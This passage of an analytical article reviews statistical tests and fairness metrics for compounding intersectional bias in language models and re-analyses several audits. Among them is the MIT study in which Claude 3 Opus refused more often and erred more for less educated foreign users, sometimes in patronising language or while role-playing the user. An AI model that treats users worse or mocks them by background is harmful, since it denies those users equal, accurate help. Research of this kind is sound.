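| Single-attribute criterion | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| Addis | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

With shuffled labels, the single-attribute criterion flagged at least one combination in every dataset. Replacing the null hypothesis almost eliminated these false flags, but the repaired criterion still missed two-thirds of the planted interactions because it measures distance from the average, which is the wrong quantity. Among interactions of 0.4 standard deviations, it found 43% of those that pointed along the combination's existing shift, slightly more than the 38% Addis found. It found none of those at a right angle to the shift, while Addis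 found 53%.

Addis produced at least one false flag in 8.7% of the datasets, against a target of 5%. In larger checks of 500 datasets per setting, this rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

The benchmark somewhat favors Addis. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the planted pattern in the table copies combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation that Addis had flagged in real answers. The planted interactions were also large, at one standard deviation of the ordinary variation between people. In a wider set of tests, Addis found 38% of the same pattern at half that size. At 0.2 standard deviations, it found at most 4% of the planted interactions in any scenario. For an error rate near 10%, 0.2 standard deviations is 6 percentage points, so a search with groups as small as these could easily miss an excess of that size.

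### Other tests against addition

Several older methods also compare each combination with an additive prediction. Per-item regression fits an interaction term for each question separately. MAIHDA is the multilevel method from health research that partially pools small groups. PERMANOVA, a permutation test common in ecology, tests a whole pair of attributes at once, so it can't identify which combination interacts. The share of datasets without planted interactions in which each method raised a false flag was:

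| Method | Nine trait scores | Separate questions | Answers rounded to a rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 8.7% | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Per-item regression, robust standard errors | 9.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| Per-item regression, ordinary standard errors | 36.0% | 100% | 100% |
| MAIHDA | not run | not run | 96.7% |
| PERMANOVA | not run | not run | 73.3% |

On unrounded answers, regression with robust standard errors, which allow the amount of noise to differ between groups, controlled false findings about as well as Addis. Regression also detected 97% of interactions confined to one question, compared with 53% for Addis, although only about half of regression's flags were correct. Addis measures one distance over all the questions, which dilutes a change in a single answer.

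An evaluator who measures only one outcome, such as the error rate, therefore has little reason to prefer Addis. They can address the same question in percentage points with a linear regression that includes interaction terms, robust standard errors and a correction for multiple tests.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons also involves a trade-off between missed interactions and false flags. With ordinary standard errors on the trait scores, switching from Bonferroni to a method that controls the false discovery rate raised the share of planted interactions found from 78% to 89%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 93% to 64%.

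### Rounding can create an interaction

The data explain much of why every method except Addis looks so bad in the last column of the table. Rahul and colleagues give an example in which a model's underlying score for a question is 2.2, and it answers 3 instead of 2 if the score is above 2.5. Two attributes each add 0.2 to the score. With either one alone, the score is 2.4 and the model still answers 2, but with both it is 2.6 and the model answers 3. The recorded answer therefore changes only when both attributes are present, even though their effects on the underlying score add exactly.

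In the benchmark, rounding moved 660 to 724 of the 738 combinations at least slightly away from addition. Most of these departures were tiny, but Addis should detect about three of them per dataset on average. The 20% family-wise error rate doesn't count these detections as errors. Under the rule the researchers had stated in advance, which counts every flag as false, the rate is 40%.

They checked whether the test was at fault by keeping the rounded noise but making the average answers exactly additive. Addis then falsely flagged an interaction in 4.7% of 2,600 datasets. So it had been correctly detecting interactions that existed on the answer scale but not on the underlying scale. Loftus described the same problem in memory experiments, and it also affects evaluations in which an AI judge grades answers from 1 to 5.

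The scores for the older methods are harder to interpret. Rahul and colleagues excused a flag only if the combination's rounding effect was large enough for Addis to detect. A method more sensitive to single questions could find other real rounding effects, which the benchmark would count as errors. MAIHDA and PERMANOVA ran on only 30 datasets, all with rounded answers, so the benchmark can't show how often they would raise false alarms without rounding.

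HInter looks for changes that appear only when two attributes are swapped together. It is vulnerable for the same reason, and it flagged nearly every question in simulated data where the effects only add. Its flags can still help a developer find inputs on which the model fails.

### Fairness metrics for combined groups

Computer scientists have also designed metrics for fairness across combinations of attributes. Boufaied and colleagues applied two of them, differential fairness and subgroup fairness, to language models, but neither metric tests for interaction.

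Differential fairness comes from Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. They start from a US guideline that treats it as evidence of discrimination if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is below 80% of another's. Instead of a fixed cut-off, they measure the largest ratio between any two groups. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

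e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome in one group)/P(outcome in the other) ≤ e^ε

In the original invented table, the largest ratio is 20%/10% = 2, so the smallest ε that satisfies the condition is ln 2, or about 0.69. An ε of 0 would mean identical rates in all four cells. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the idea to other rates, such as the false positive rate.

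Limiting the metric across every combination of attributes also limits the disparity for each attribute separately. For example, if no combination of education and English proficiency has more than twice another's error rate, then less educated users as a whole can't have more than twice the error rate of more educated users. This is because a group's error rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it must fall between the lowest and the highest of them.

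Subgroup fairness comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). For each group, an auditor calculates

|overall rate − group's rate| × group's share of the population

and the largest result must stay below a chosen limit. The auditor can include single attributes and combinations in the list of groups. The aim is to prevent what *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* calls fairness gerrymandering, in which a system looks fair for each attribute but treats some combinations badly.

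The second factor keeps small groups, whose rates are noisy, from dominating the result, but it also makes them easy to overlook. In an example by Foulds and colleagues, 80% of the majority but only 10% of a minority get a good outcome. The result is 0.175 if the two groups are equally large but only 0.007 if the minority is 1% of the population, although minority members fare just as badly in both cases.

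Three invented models show why these metrics can't detect compounding. The four cells are of equal size, and subgroup unfairness is the largest result over all the cells and single attributes:

| Model | Neither disadvantage | Non-native only | Less educated only | Both | Excess, in points | ε | Subgroup unfairness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 10% | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
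| Harm needs both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | +10 | 0.69 | 1.88 |
| Either is enough | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −10 | 0.69 | 1.88 |

Differential fairness is the same for all three models because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Subgroup unfairness is the same for the last two models, although one compounds by 10 points and the other falls 10 points short of addition. This metric measures distance from the average regardless of direction, so it does not distinguish one group that fares unusually badly from one that fares unusually well.

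An example in Foulds and colleagues' paper shows that ε can be large without compounding. They recast medical data as university admissions by race and gender, with rejection rates of 6.9%, 13.3%, 27.0% and 31.3%. The highest rate is 4.5 times the lowest, which gives an ε of 1.51, but the combined gap is about 2 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate gaps.

Gerrymandering in its purest form is an exception. Suppose the error rate is 20% for users with both disadvantages or neither, and 10% for users with only one. If the four subgroups are the same size, neither attribute shows a gap on its own, because the error rate is 15% for users with or without that disadvantage. The differences between subgroups must then come from an interaction, so a high subgroup score does reveal an interaction when each attribute taken alone shows equal rates.

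Finding the worst-treated group can also be difficult. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. That problem is hard in general, but when there are only a few attributes, an evaluator can check every group.

### Turning many gaps into one score

Eight groups have 28 pairwise gaps, but developers often want a single number to compare models. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) examines how to summarize the gaps in one number. An evaluator can compare groups with each other or with the average, combine the gaps in several ways, and give some groups more weight. Most existing work uses only the worst gap.

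The way an audit combines the gaps between groups can reverse a fairness ranking. Monnier and colleagues trained seven income classifiers on US census data and compared their true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each classifier was the fairest under at least one way of combining the gaps. One was the fairest when judged by the largest gap between groups, but the most biased when judged by the share of gaps above a threshold. In simulations, the rankings tended to diverge more as the number of groups increased.

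They recommend choosing a score according to the pattern that the evaluator most wants to avoid. For example, an evaluator who wants to avoid leaving one group far behind the rest could use the largest distance from the average. This would penalise the invented model that harms only users with both disadvantages. But the model that harms everyone except the reference group would get the same score, so the evaluator would still need the four rates to tell the two models apart.

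The worst gap also depends partly on chance. If every group has a true error rate of 10% and the evaluator asks 1,000 independent questions per group, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is about 2 points with four groups and nearly 5 points with 100. Adding attributes creates more groups, so it can make a model look less fair even when its true error rates are equal across groups.

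### Do the metrics respond to interactions at all?

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested this with simulated loan decisions in five datasets of 10,000 applicants each. One dataset had no bias, one had bias by a single attribute, one had separate effects of gender and race, one had an effect only for the combination, and one had both separate and combined effects.

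Kanubala and Valera measured bias in the decisions with four metrics, including subgroup unfairness and a version of differential fairness. All four were higher for the data with separate effects than for the data with only a combined effect, and highest for the data with both. They conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias than to non-additive bias. All four metrics also rose when they strengthened either kind of bias.

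The conclusion that the metrics don't separate the two kinds of bias is sound, and it follows by arithmetic alone from the three invented models above. The claim that the metrics respond more to additive bias has weaker support, partly because the "additive" data may contain interactions.

Kanubala and Valera define interaction by the usual contrast of probabilities, but their general formula adds the effects of gender and race, then passes the sum through a curve such as the logistic. Their coefficients for the additive data are 0.85 and 0.90. On a logistic curve with a reference approval rate of 20%, these would give rates of 36.9% and 38.1% for the groups with one attribute and 59.0% for the group with both, an interaction of +4 percentage points. With a reference rate of 50%, the same coefficients would give an interaction of −6 percentage points.

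The detailed recipe for the data replaces the curve with a threshold that depends on gender and race, and applicants get a loan if their score is high enough. The difficulty remains, because the same shift in the threshold can affect many applicants or few, depending on how many have scores near it. But if the shifts are small compared with the spread of scores, the departure from addition will also be small.

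The dataset with only a combined effect doesn't fit the paper's definitions either. Kanubala and Valera use "intersectional" only for cases in which neither attribute has an average effect. But if three groups have the same approval rate and the fourth has a different one, each attribute does have an average effect. Under their definitions, this dataset belongs in the same category as the one with both kinds of bias.

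The strengths of the two biases are also hard to compare. In the additive data, the coefficients for the group with both attributes sum to 1.75, while in the combined-effect data the single coefficient is 2.00. Other things being equal, a metric that uses only the highest and lowest rates should therefore be slightly higher for the combined-effect data, but it was higher for the additive data. This might be because the simulation also allows gender and race to influence education and income, or it might be due to chance, since the researchers drew each dataset only once.

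The results on unbiased data are also less reassuring than they look. All four metrics were close to zero, but the researchers had rescaled each one to make its lowest value across the five datasets 0. A zero therefore means only that the unbiased data scored lowest of the five.

### Looking for the worst-off group

A hospital choosing a chatbot may only want to know whether any group of patients gets far more wrong answers than the others, and it doesn't need an interaction test to find out. Foulds and colleagues list five requirements for an intersectional definition of fairness, including protection for every combination of attributes and for minorities in particular. None of them requires the combined harm to exceed the sum of the harms linked to each attribute. This fits the view that the harms Crenshaw wrote about include some that only add up. On this view, differential fairness measures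 what it should, but it is a mistake to cite a high ε as evidence of compounding.

However, a developer can improve any measure of gaps by making the system worse for the people it serves best. If the reference group's error rate rises until every group is at 20%, ε falls to zero even though nobody gets better answers. Himmelreich and colleagues avoid this with their minimum standard for every group. They also object that some existing metrics "lower the fairness bar" for small groups.

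Even the single-attribute criterion can support the claim that a group is worse off than users with either disadvantage alone. An evaluator can compare p11 with p10 and with p01, and make the claim only if p11 is significantly higher than both. A single combination needs no correction for multiple tests, because both results must be significant.

Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 independent questions per group and observes the error rates in the original invented table. The 20% rate is significantly higher than both the 16% and 14% rates in one-sided tests at the 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, so the data do not establish whether the disparities compound.

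## Did the MIT study of less educated and non-native users show compounding?

The study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed compounding for one of its three models, Claude 3 Opus, at least with the few invented users it tested. Their significance tests can't distinguish compounding from addition, so this conclusion comes from the rates in their tables. When users had both less education and a foreign background, Claude 3 Opus refused far more often, and made far more errors on science questions, than adding the separate disparities would predict. The same arithmetic gives no consistent excess for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

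Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted the study in June 2024, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published it in 2026. The models they tested were all from early 2024, and the Llama version was small, with 8 billion parameters.

### The invented users

The researchers put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and instructed the model to reply with one of the answer choices. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused, counting any response that didn't choose an answer as a refusal. As a control, they asked every question with no biography.

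The study used four characters to compare education and English proficiency. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect". Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas, fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei comes from a small Russian village and also fixes old cars. The researchers adapted the first biography from an earlier study and had GPT-4 write the others.

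To compare education and country of origin, the MIT researchers wrote four matched biographies, two of Americans and two of Iranians. The two biographies for each country use nearly the same wording and describe users who have the same hobbies and differ only in education.

A larger set of biographies has a man and a woman from each of the US, Iran and China at each level of education. The biographies of highly educated people come from the web pages of real PhD students, with names, countries and universities changed. The researchers couldn't find suitable real biographies of less educated people, so they had GPT-4 adapt existing ones.

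### What the chi-square tests compared

A chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the difference between two sets of counts. Here, each test compared the counts of right and wrong answers for one biography with those for the control. Testing for an interaction requires four error rates, and each of these tests involved only two.

Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 questions wrong for the control and for the reference group, 12% for users with only one disadvantage, and 14% for users with both. Only the group with both differs significantly from the control (p = 0.006, against 0.15 for each group with one). A table that marks significant differences with asterisks would appear to show no effect of either disadvantage alone and a strong effect of the two together, even though the excess over the sum of their separate effects is zero.

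The control is also the wrong baseline, because adding a biography can itself change a model's answers. Llama 3 got 11.3% of the SciQ questions wrong with no biography but 32.6% wrong for the more educated American in the matched set. The excess for the less educated Iranian is +17.8 points with that American as the reference group, but −3.5 points if the control is used instead.

Another problem with the comparison of education and English is that Poole-Dayan and colleagues show its accuracies only in a bar chart. Their tables give exact rates for refusals and for errors by education and origin, so readers can check those results for an excess.

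### Refusals

The refusal rates combine both datasets and group users by education and by whether they are American or foreign:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated (p00) | US, less educated (p10) | Foreign, more educated (p01) | Foreign, less educated (p11) | Excess, in points | Ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.32% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% | +7.4 | 3.2 |
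| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% | +0.04 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 | 1.95% | 1.16% | 1.55% | 0.6% | 1.83% | +0.8 | 2.3 |

For Claude, less education alone lowered refusals by 0.3 points, and a foreign background alone raised them by 0.5. Together they raised refusals by 7.6 points, far more than the 0.2 points that the separate effects add up to.

The paper doesn't give the number of responses behind each rate. If each cell had only one pass through the 1,817 questions and the answers were independent, the standard error of Claude's excess would be about 1.0 point, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio measure would run from 2.0 to 5.0. The correct-answer measure from the two-number scale check is 1.08 when applied to questions Claude didn't refuse, so its refusals compound on all the usual scales.

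GPT-4 has the highest ratio measure of the three models, but it means almost nothing. A rate of 0.05% is less than one refusal in a single pass through the questions, and rounding alone could put the ratio measure anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. GPT-4 also refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than more educated Americans, so there was no joint disparity.

Llama 3 is harder to judge. With one pass per cell, the standard error of its 0.8-point excess is about 0.5, so the confidence interval includes zero, though it wouldn't with four passes. Either way, Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than the control with no biography.

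The foreign group also appears to include both the biographies in poor English and those that differ mainly in country, so the result is about a foreign background in general and can't show that limited English was the cause.

### Claude's errors by education and origin

These are Claude's error rates for the matched set and for the men in the larger set. Refusals count as errors because accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

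| Test and biographies | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated | Excess, in points (standard error) | Error measure | Correct-answer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, matched set | 5.9% | 8.3% | 5.2% | 30.7% | +23.1 (2.0) | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| TruthfulQA, matched set | 23.5% | 25.9% | 22.6% | 33.8% | +8.7 (3.1) | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| SciQ, men | 4.8% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 20.2% | +10.2 (1.9) | 1.77 | 1.13 |
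| TruthfulQA, men | 19.3% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 25.3% | −5.1 (3.0) | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The standard errors assume a single run and independent answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they ran every experiment four times, but each of these percentages matches a whole number of questions out of 817 or 1,000, which averages over four runs usually wouldn't. If the figures come from four runs, the true standard errors are smaller. They are probably smaller anyway because every biography came with the same questions, but calculating how much smaller requires the answers to each question. The standard errors also don't account for the choice of biographies, which matters more.

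In the first three rows, both measures are above 1, so the disparities compound in percentage points, ratios and odds ratios. In the last row, both are below 1, but the shortfall isn't statistically significant (its confidence interval runs from −11.0 to +0.7 points). There, the less educated Iranian man fared about as well on TruthfulQA as the less educated American man, as if the two disadvantages overlapped.

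The SciQ result for the matched set also passes the strongest test for errors that occur only when a user has both attributes. Claude got 307 of the 1,000 questions wrong for the less educated Iranian and made 194 errors in total for the other three users, so it got at least 113 questions wrong only for the less educated Iranian. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because the researchers left sampling at its default setting, but chance can't explain such a high error rate for one user.

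The published rates don't show how many of the 307 errors were refusals. Claude refused 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users on average, but the rate for this biography could have been much higher. The excess might therefore come mostly from refusals, mostly from wrong answers, or from both.

### The same calculation for every biography

The larger set also includes women and Chinese users. With the American of the same sex and set as the reference, the excess in percentage points is:

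| Less educated user | Claude, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, matched set | +23.1 | +8.7 | +17.8 | −4.5 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Iranian man | +10.2 | −5.1 | +1.2 | −5.0 | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| Iranian woman | +7.8 | −4.0 | −2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −4.1 |
| Chinese man | +8.0 | +1.0 | +2.9 | −4.3 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
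| Chinese woman | +9.1 | +5.6 | +1.9 | −3.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| *Typical standard error* | *1.9* | *3.0* | *2.4* | *3.5* | *1.4* | *2.8* |

Claude's excess on SciQ is more than four standard errors above zero for all five users. With 30 results in the table, a Bonferroni correction requires about 3.1 standard errors, so all five pass. The five results aren't independent, because the Iranian and Chinese men share the same American comparisons, as do the women. The evidence is also weaker when expressed as ratios. For the Iranian woman, the error measure is 1.36, with an interval from 0.90 to 2.06.

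Claude's TruthfulQA results give mixed evidence of compounding. The 8.7-point excess in the matched set is significant on its own (p = 0.005) but not after the correction, and both Iranian users in the larger set have a negative excess.

Llama 3 has one large excess, +17.8 points on SciQ, but almost no joint disparity. In the matched set, less education alone lowered its error rate by 6.8 points and Iranian origin alone lowered it by 9.5. The two together raised it by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The less educated Iranian was therefore hardly worse off than the more educated American, and the excess reflects only the loss of two apparent advantages when the attributes were combined. In the larger set, Llama did about as well for educated users as with no biography, but its error rate was roughly 14 points higher for less educated users. It showed no clear difference by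 country.

GPT-4 shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In the larger set, its error rate on SciQ was 2 to 3 points higher for less educated users, wherever they came from. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that low education significantly compounds the effects of country of origin, and mention that all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated biographies. For GPT-4 and Llama, that drop is evidence of an education gap but not of compounding. The data don't rule out a small compounding effect for GPT-4, however, since the confidence interval on SciQ in the matched set runs from −1.1 to +3.9 points.

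The data support the claim that Claude 3 Opus made disproportionately many errors on science questions when a biography described someone both less educated and from Iran or China. Its refusals support a similar claim about less educated foreign users. The data don't support a general claim about language models or about TruthfulQA.

### How far the biographies can carry the claim

Both sets of biographies describe a less educated Iranian, but the results differ greatly. On SciQ, the excess is 12.9 points larger in the matched set than for the men in the larger set (standard error 2.7). On TruthfulQA, the excess differs between the sets by 13.8 points (standard error 4.3). Chance in which questions were sampled can't easily explain differences this large, so the wording of the biographies, or details such as the hobbies they mention, must matter a great deal.

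Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the same tables and found no systematic differences between human-written and synthetic biographies. That may be true of average accuracy, but the interaction changes sign between the two on TruthfulQA.

The man and woman in each pair differ only in name, so the study has just two distinct wordings for less educated Iranians, which is too few to support any claim about such people in general. Treating +23.1 and +10.2 as two random draws from all possible wordings gives an average excess of 16.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −65 to +99.

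The comparison of education and English uses only one biography for each combination, and each biography contains several cues. The educated non-native speaker is an Indian woman and the less educated one is a Russian man. Claude refused to discuss subjects such as nuclear power, weapons and drugs with less educated users from Iran or Russia, and a model might well be more likely to refuse a question about bombs from a Russian than from an Indian, whatever their education.

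The way the researchers made the biographies in the larger set could itself create an excess. They asked GPT-4 to adapt a biography to a new country and make it sound "realistically how they would say it in English". A less educated Iranian may therefore write worse English than a less educated American, while the educated Iranian's English comes from a real PhD student's web page. If Claude was reacting to broken English, that cue would be strongest in the biographies of less educated non-native speakers.

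### Answering a user or playing one

Some of Claude's replies suggest that it was playing the person in the biography instead of answering the user. One begins with the stage direction "\*speaks in simple, broken English\*" and explains that people in "my village" don't worry about complicated money matters. In another, Claude says that its own schooling was mostly reading, writing and arithmetic. The system prompt deliberately didn't tell the models what to do with the biography, and a model could take a first-person text followed by a question as a request to play that person.

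A model that plays an unschooled villager might get science questions wrong because the villager would, which could explain the excess. That would still be a serious fault in a chatbot that stores facts about its users, the use the researchers had in mind (they mention ChatGPT's memory feature). But a clearer prompt might remove it, and the result would then be weak evidence of how Claude treated less educated foreigners who simply asked for help. An evaluator could test this by adding a sentence that says the biography describes the user and checking whether the excess remains.

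The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. They report these figures only by education, so the figures can't show compounding. One mocking reply listed under less educated foreign users mentions car repair and whittling wood, which are the hobbies of Jimmy, the Texan. Claude may have been replying to a foreign user's biography that GPT-4 adapted from Jimmy's. But if the researchers counted any refusals to Jimmy as refusals to foreign users, the 7.4-point excess is too large.

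Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the disparities could come from biased training data and the use of human ratings in training. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so models could learn to give less accurate answers to less educated people. The researchers add that models may also reproduce a common human bias by treating non-native speakers as less educated.

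This could plausibly explain each disparity, but it doesn't obviously explain an excess. If foreign origin mattered only because it suggested little schooling, it should matter less once the biography states how much schooling the user had. The two disparities would then overlap, as they seem to for the Iranians in the larger set on TruthfulQA. Claude's excess on SciQ needs another explanation, such as role-play or extra caution about sensitive topics.

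The researchers acknowledge several limits of the study. Users don't usually introduce themselves with a biography, and caricature in the model-written biographies may exaggerate the results. The study covered few countries, used only English questions, and didn't measure effects on real users. The researchers think the pattern for Iran and China might extend to other Asian countries, but they don't claim that it does.

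### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the MIT test on models from 2025 or 2026, so its results cover only three models from 2024. Several newer studies are relevant to parts of it.

The gap for non-native English persists. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real users' requests for help with writing into 190,911 versions of varying fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric but didn't copy spelling mistakes. The study varied only fluency, so it can't show whether less education would widen the gap.

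The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested whether models react to a stated identity or to the way someone writes. It analyzed over 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B on gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English with no stated identity. If Claude 3 Opus behaved the same way, some of its refusals may have depended on the biography stating the user's background outright.

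Haq and Saldías describe their design as a way to test the interaction between stated identity and dialect. But no user in the study both states an identity and writes in dialect, so the interaction cannot be calculated.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, did fill all four cells, though with typing errors in place of education. They rewrote test questions to imitate beginners' English from eight language backgrounds, added typos, and measured each change alone and both together. On MMLU, non-native English with no typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, and severe typos in standard English lowered it by 4.9. The two together lowered it by 19.7, very close to the 20.2 that addition predicts. (The paper gives this model an average shortfall from addition of about 10.8 points, which doesn't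 match the accuracies it prints.)

Llama 3 8B, which the MIT study also tested, lost 20.6 points of accuracy from non-native English and 19.1 from severe typos, but only 26.9 from both together. If the two losses had added up, its accuracy would have been about 29%, barely better than guessing, so the smaller combined loss is probably a floor effect.

The results were different in open-ended conversations, which another model graded for quality. With both changes combined, the scores of ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by more than the sum of the drops from each change alone, while Qwen2.5 7B's score fell by less.

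## What have other audits of language models found?

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 test for compounding or measure gaps between combined groups, but most use definitions or metrics that additive effects alone can satisfy. Comparing their figures with an additive prediction removes much of the evidence for compounding. A few interactions remain, though one of the clearest is the opposite of compounding. These interactions vary with the model, the outcome and the wording of the prompt.

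### Gaps that widen with each added attribute

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) explain mathematics and science problems to different students. Each prompt described a student in India or the United States by attributes such as income, disability, type of college, and caste or race. The study measured each explanation's grade level by averaging three readability formulas. All four models wrote simpler explanations for low-income students than for high-income students, and the gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

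They conclude that the effects compound non-additively, because combined disadvantages produce gaps "larger than any single dimension predicts". Purely additive effects can also meet this single-attribute criterion. The gap between the two extreme profiles grows with every attribute that has an effect, whether or not the attributes interact.

Their second piece of evidence is that the grade levels became more spread out as the profiles grew longer. The researchers started with gender and then added income, caste and college tier. The variance of GPT-4o-mini's grade levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31. But if attributes are assigned independently and their effects add, the variances add too:

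total variance = variance within profiles + variance due to gender + variance due to income + …

No term can be negative, so each new attribute with an effect raises the total, and a rising variance is no evidence of interaction.

The separate effects here are also too small to explain most of the rise. In the experiment's final stage, which added disability, differences between income levels account for about 0.09 of the variance among students without a disability. Differences between castes account for about 0.02, and so do differences between college tiers among all students. Together, these make up less than a tenth of the 1.54 increase, and the two-way interactions in the paper's tables are too small to account for the rest. A longer profile may simply make the model's explanations vary more from one problem to the next.

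Worst-case metrics have a similar problem. In *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) collected 2,170 answers that people in Kenya wrote in Swahili about their health and their doctors. Language models predicted the writers' scores on a health survey, for example whether a writer's trust in doctors was high or low. One of the fairness metrics is the largest gap between any subgroup's true positive rate, the share of high scorers that a model correctly identifies, and the overall rate. The researchers calculated it for combinations of two, three and more attributes.

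The worst gap between a group's rate and the overall rate can never shrink when an evaluator divides every group further. Suppose a model identifies 65% of all high scorers but only 60% of the women among them. If the evaluator splits the women by age, the rates for older and younger women must average 60%, so at least one of them is 60% or lower. The worst gap is therefore still at least 5 points, and it will usually be larger.

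Chance also widens the worst gap as the groups get smaller. If a model had a 65% chance of identifying each high scorer, whatever their group, and the data included 1,000 high scorers, the expected worst gap would be about 4 points with two yes-or-no attributes and about 20 points with five.

Oketch and colleagues also compare how often a model predicts a high score for opposite groups, such as older women and younger men. This leaves out older men and younger women, whose rates an evaluator would need to tell whether the combined disparity is larger than the sum of the separate disparities for age and gender. Unlike most audits, the study uses text from real people who reported their own attributes. The same data could support a test for compounding if each comparison included all four groups.

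### Penalties for students that mostly add

Gupta and colleagues also publish tables for GPT-4o-mini that they label as interactions. The significance tests in these tables compare disabled with non-disabled students separately at each income level. The gap is significant at every level, but the tables don't include a test for an interaction, which would check whether the gap is larger at one level than at another.

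The averages in the tables are enough to calculate the excess. Here, a positive gap means simpler explanations than the reference group received. The reference group is high-income students without a disability in the first row, General-category students without a disability in the next three, and high-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in the last. (The General category consists of castes without reserved college places.)

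| Students with both attributes | Separate gaps, in grade levels | Their sum | Joint gap | Excess (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, disability | 0.68 (income), 0.63 (disability) | 1.31 | 1.46 | +0.15 (0.17) |
| Scheduled Tribe, disability | −0.16 (caste), 0.74 (disability) | 0.58 | 0.90 | +0.32 (0.24) |
| Scheduled Caste, disability | 0.19 (caste), 0.74 (disability) | 0.93 | 0.74 | −0.20 (0.21) |
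| Other Backward Classes, disability | −0.19 (caste), 0.74 (disability) | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 (0.20) |
| Low income, state college | 0.92 (income), 0.38 (college) | 1.30 | 1.15 | −0.15 (about 0.3) |

None of the five excesses is significantly different from zero, and three are negative. In the first row, the separate gaps add up to 90% of the joint gap. In the last row, the paper attributes the 1.15-level gap to an interaction between college and income, but that gap is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gaps.

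Gupta and colleagues highlight students from the Scheduled Tribes, India's legally recognised indigenous communities, because the disability gap was largest for them, at 1.06 grade levels. But this is the largest of four estimates, and the largest of several tends to be too high. If disability had the same effect in all four caste categories, chance alone would make the gaps vary at least this much about 15% of the time.

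Another of their results is also consistent with additive penalties. In a separate experiment in which every student attended an IIT, disability lowered GPT-4o-mini's grade level by 0.68, close to the average gap of 0.72 in the main experiment. The researchers rightly conclude that an elite college doesn't protect disabled students from the penalty, but a penalty that is about the same at every college is additive rather than compounding.

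The data don't prove that the effects add exactly. For low income and disability, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from −0.19 to +0.49, so the excess could be almost as large as the disability gap. The standard errors treat the explanations as independent, and matching explanations of the same problem would probably make the estimates more precise. The groups also differ in size, so their mix of other attributes may differ a little.

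It is also unclear how harmful a lower grade level is. The formulas measure the length of words and sentences, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level helps students most. They do give one example in which a student missed material because the explanation was simplified. With a limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words), Qwen's explanation for a disadvantaged student used all the space on basic concepts, while its explanation for a privileged student reached the advanced steps.

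### Identities that do interact

Rahul and colleagues ran Addis, their test for departures from an additive prediction, on 13 open-weight models with up to 24 billion parameters. The models rated 10,000 invented Indian people on traits such as extraversion, anxiety and depression, so the results don't measure how well models serve users. On the trait scores, Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs of attribute values, or 3.0%. On the individual questionnaire answers, which contain more information, it flagged 55, or 7.5%.

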